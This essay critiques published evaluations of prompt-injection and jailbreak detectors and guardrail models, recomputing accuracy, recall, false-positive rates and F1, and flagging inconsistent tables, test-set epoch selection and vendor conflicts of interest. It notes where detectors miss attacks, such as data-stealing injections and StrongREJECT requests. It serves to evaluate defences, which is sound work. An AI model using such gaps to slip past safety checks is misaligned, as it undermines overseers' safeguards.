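Rahman, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuned Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, on 546 prompts from Deepset's injection dataset and tested it on 116. They report 99.13% accuracy, 100% precision and 98.33% recall, but the recall figure doesn't match their table of decisions.

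| | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Benign flagged | Benign let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed table | 114 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Implied by the reported rates | 59 | 1 | 0 | 56 |

The printed counts would mean that the test contained 115 attacks and one benign prompt. Recall would be 114 / 115, or 99.13%, but the reported recall is 98.33%, which is 59 / 60.

The dataset's class balance shows that the printed table is wrong and that the reported recall is probably right. Munirathinam counted 60 attacks and 56 benign prompts in the same test split. Rahman and colleagues' results for XLM-RoBERTa before fine-tuning fit those totals. Its recall of 71.67% is 43 / 60, its precision of 55.13% is 43 / 78, and its accuracy of 55.17% is 64 / 116. Accuracy alone could not have revealed the mistake, because both versions of the table have 115 correct decisions.

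The choice of training epoch also favours the headline result. Rahman and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, measured performance on the test prompts along the way, and reported the peak. Over the last ten epochs, accuracy stayed at 98.27%, which means two errors instead of the one at the peak. The difference is only one prompt, but the procedure uses the test set to choose the model. They could have set aside some of the 546 training prompts to choose the epoch.

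One error in 116 is a good result, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 95% to almost 100%.

The table of competing models is much weaker evidence. Four of its rows are fake-news detectors tested on news articles or posts from the social network Weibo, so their accuracies (80.54% to 89.84%) can't show whether XLM-RoBERTa is good at finding injections. Another row is XLM-RoBERTa without fine-tuning, which did only slightly better than the 51.7% accuracy (60 of 116) you would get by flagging every prompt.

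The table omits the strongest relevant baseline. deepset's *How to Prevent Prompt Injections*, which introduced the dataset, also released a DeBERTa classifier with 99.1% accuracy and one error on the held-out prompts. XLM-RoBERTa's best epoch equalled this classifier, which anyone could already download. The best competitor in the table on the same data, a logistic regression on multilingual BERT embeddings, had 96.55% accuracy, or 112 correct decisions, three fewer than XLM-RoBERTa.

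The test is narrow as well as small. According to HiddenLayer, the dataset mainly contains attempts to provoke politically biased text. A detector could do very well on it and still miss an injection that tries to steal data.

### A ranking by recall

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ranked 14 guardrail models by recall on 79,331 texts, of which 43,393 (54.7%) were labelled unsafe. They argue that missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content. That may be true for some applications, but a detector that flagged everything would come first in their ranking, with a recall of 100%.

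It would also have an F1 of 0.707, higher than eight of the 14 models. The paper doesn't print FPRs, but readers can calculate them. Qwen Guard, the winner, caught 36,437 of the 43,393 unsafe texts (a recall of 0.8397). Its precision was 0.6879, so it must have flagged 52,969 texts in total, including 16,532 safe ones. There were 35,938 safe texts, so its FPR was 46%.

| Model | Recall | FPR (derived) | F1 |
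|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything (derived) | 100% | 100% | 0.707 |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 46.0% | 0.756 |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31.2% | 0.761 |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 25.1% | 0.726 |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 6.9% | 0.613 |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 11.9% | 0.586 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 11.0% | 0.468 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 7.2% | 0.380 |

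A report should state how labelling decisions affect its rankings. For example, Harsh and colleagues rank Qwen Guard first, counting its "controversial" label as unsafe, but report that it would have ranked tenth if they had counted the label as safe.

Publishing both versions also allows a fairer comparison than the ranking itself. With the stricter rule, Qwen Guard caught more unsafe texts and raised fewer false alarms than ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 4 or GPT-OSS Safeguard. A difference in thresholds can't explain that, so Qwen Guard was the better detector on these texts and labels. A difference in thresholds could explain its lead over Nemotron Safety, which had lower recall but far fewer false alarms.

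The paper's AUROC column can't settle the matter because it seems to describe each model's single operating point rather than its performance across thresholds. For Qwen Guard, the average of TPR and 1 − FPR is 0.69, the same as its printed AUROC, and the two values also match for the other models I checked.

The labels are another source of doubt. All the safe texts and 73% of the unsafe ones come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. Their labels come from an automated toxicity score with a cut-off of 0.5. More than half of these texts (37,513 of 67,521) would change label if the cut-off moved from 0.4 to 0.6, so some of the "false alarms" may be reasonable decisions about borderline content.

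The score behind each label is also an average for the opening and its continuation, but the paper says that it tested the models only on prompts. If the models didn't receive the continuations, some of their "misses" may be harmless openings with toxic continuations.

Harsh and colleagues justify the 0.5 cut-off partly by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their results all five leading models have a higher F1 at 0.4. A cut-off that determines the correct labels should in any case depend on what people consider harmful rather than on how well the detectors score.

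Some of the published results are also inconsistent. ShieldGemma's precision is 82.2% in the main table, but the counts in a figure give 24.9 / (24.9 + 11.7), or 68.0%. The figure also implies an FPR of about 26% instead of 12%. Qwen Guard leads ShieldGemma under the stricter rule in either version, and more clearly with the figure's numbers.

The paper provides little evidence for or against its claim that larger models aren't safer. It mentions an inverse correlation between model size and detection, but the coefficient it reports is slightly positive (0.21) and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.48). The models also differ in training data, definitions of harm and thresholds.

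The ranking is of little use to a reader interested in jailbreaks. The two sources closest to requests made to a chatbot, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, contribute 257 of the 79,331 texts, or 0.3%. Qwen Guard caught only 54.5% of the StrongREJECT requests, while the next four models in the ranking caught all of them.

### Contradictory rows in IBM's tables

Zizzo and colleagues publish one table for familiar sources, one for unseen sources and one for both together, so readers can check the tables against each other. The familiar set has 1,844 attacks and the unseen set has 376, so the combined recall should be (1,844 × familiar recall + 376 × unseen recall) / 2,220.

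| Defence | Familiar recall | Unseen recall | Combined recall, calculated | Combined recall, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 0.916 | 0.944 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.733 | 0.497 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.264 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.155 | 0.845 |

Nine of the 11 rows in the combined table pass this check. The other two belong to Azure AI Content Safety and OpenAI Moderation.

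Azure's results on the familiar and unseen sets are identical to three decimal places, and they can't be right for the familiar set. A recall of 0.585 there means about 765 missed attacks, so accuracy could be at most 1 − 765 / 11,387, or 0.933, but the printed accuracy is 0.983.

The same figures are possible on the unseen set, where attacks are much rarer. If the unseen and combined rows are both correct, Azure caught about 366 of the 1,844 familiar attacks, a recall of 0.20. This estimate shouldn't replace the missing result, because at least one of the paper's Azure rows is wrong.

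OpenAI Moderation's printed accuracy is 0.865 on the familiar set, 0.966 on the unseen set, and 0.086 on the combined set. The first two rows imply a combined accuracy of about 0.914 and a recall of about 0.155. Subtracting each from 1 gives the printed accuracy of 0.086 and recall of 0.845. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The separate tables show nearly the opposite of the combined table, in which OpenAI's service appears to catch most attacks and flag nearly everything else. Neither row affects the comparison between DeBERTa and Granite Guardian. Anyone who wants to correct the tables can start from IBM's published code.

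### When a seller publishes the ranking

IBM also develops Granite Guardian, one of the detectors in its own tables. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the paper's results, though its main conclusion, that small classifiers did about as well as much larger defences, doesn't favour the product. Results need checking even when there is no conflict of interest. Rahman and colleagues, who list university affiliations and public research grants, had no product to sell and still published a faulty table.

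It helps to separate three roles, because "independent" may describe only one of them.

| Ranking | Who built the test | Who ran the detectors | Who reports the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark by Zizzo and colleagues | IBM | IBM | IBM |
| Guardrails AI's jailbreak ranking | Guardrails AI | Guardrails AI | Guardrails AI |
| IBM's account of GuardBench | European Commission researchers | Not stated | IBM |

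Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks the company's own jailbreak detector first, with a score of 0.8118, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku second, with 0.8101. Its conclusion calls the company's detector the top performer and identifies the score as maximum F1, which is a detector's F1 score at its most favourable threshold.

The lead of 0.0017 is tiny. If the winning detector caught 2,400 of the 2,950 attacks the index lists by type, for example, about 12 fewer errors would account for its whole lead. The index gives no confidence interval or count of the cases where the two detectors disagree, so readers can't tell whether their performance differs.

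The index also doesn't list the number of benign prompts, which readers need to interpret F1. A detector that flags every prompt would score 0.667 if there were 2,950 benign prompts, and would score higher than the winner if there were fewer than about 1,370. Readers could count them in the linked dataset, but the index should list the number beside the scores.

The latency column's values also seem too low for milliseconds, though they would be plausible in seconds. It lists 1.8267 ms for Claude 3 Haiku, a large model accessed over the internet, and 0.0119 ms for the fastest classifier. By comparison, Zizzo and colleagues measured 12 to 19 ms for small transformers on a GPU.

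The index still shows that the two leading detectors are well ahead of the third, which scored 0.7398. Its breakdown by attack type also shows that more than a third of the attacks are role-play or hypothetical scenarios. But "about as good as Claude 3 Haiku on our test" would be a better summary than "top performer".

IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes a test in which the benchmark's builders and the models' developer were more separate. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built the benchmark, GuardBench, from 40 datasets, five of them new. IBM reports that its models held six of the top ten places and that the best four scored 86% or 85%. The best model from another company scored 82%.

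It helps that an outside team chose the data, because IBM couldn't pick datasets that suited its models. But it isn't clear from the post who ran those models. The GuardBench paper came out before IBM released them, so the original study can't have included their results. If IBM ran the models and submitted the scores, only the benchmark was independent. If the European researchers ran them, the results are stronger evidence, and IBM should say so.

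Six places in the top ten are also weaker evidence than they seem. The six models are versions of one family and probably share much of their training data, so they are likely to succeed and fail on the same prompts. The post doesn't name the metric used for the percentages either. Because the 40 datasets cover harmful content in several languages, a high average doesn't show how well a model detects jailbreaks.

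An IBM researcher says in the post that the models did well on benchmarks the team "hadn't tested them on". This rules out repeated tuning on those tests, but the training data could still contain similar prompts. A more useful statement would name the datasets IBM checked for overlap and give the results.

Lakera, which sells the detector Lakera Guard, promises more specifically that it will never directly train the detector on any inputs from its own benchmark, PINT. The word "directly" matters because some of those inputs come from Lakera's private database of attacks and from a game it runs, in which players try to trick a model. Lakera could keep its promise and still train on other attacks from the same players.

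A seller can make its ranking more credible by fixing the thresholds before the test, inviting the other developers to check how it configured their detectors, and asking an outside group with no product in the comparison to run the final test. It can also give that group every detector's output on every prompt so that the group can recalculate the results.
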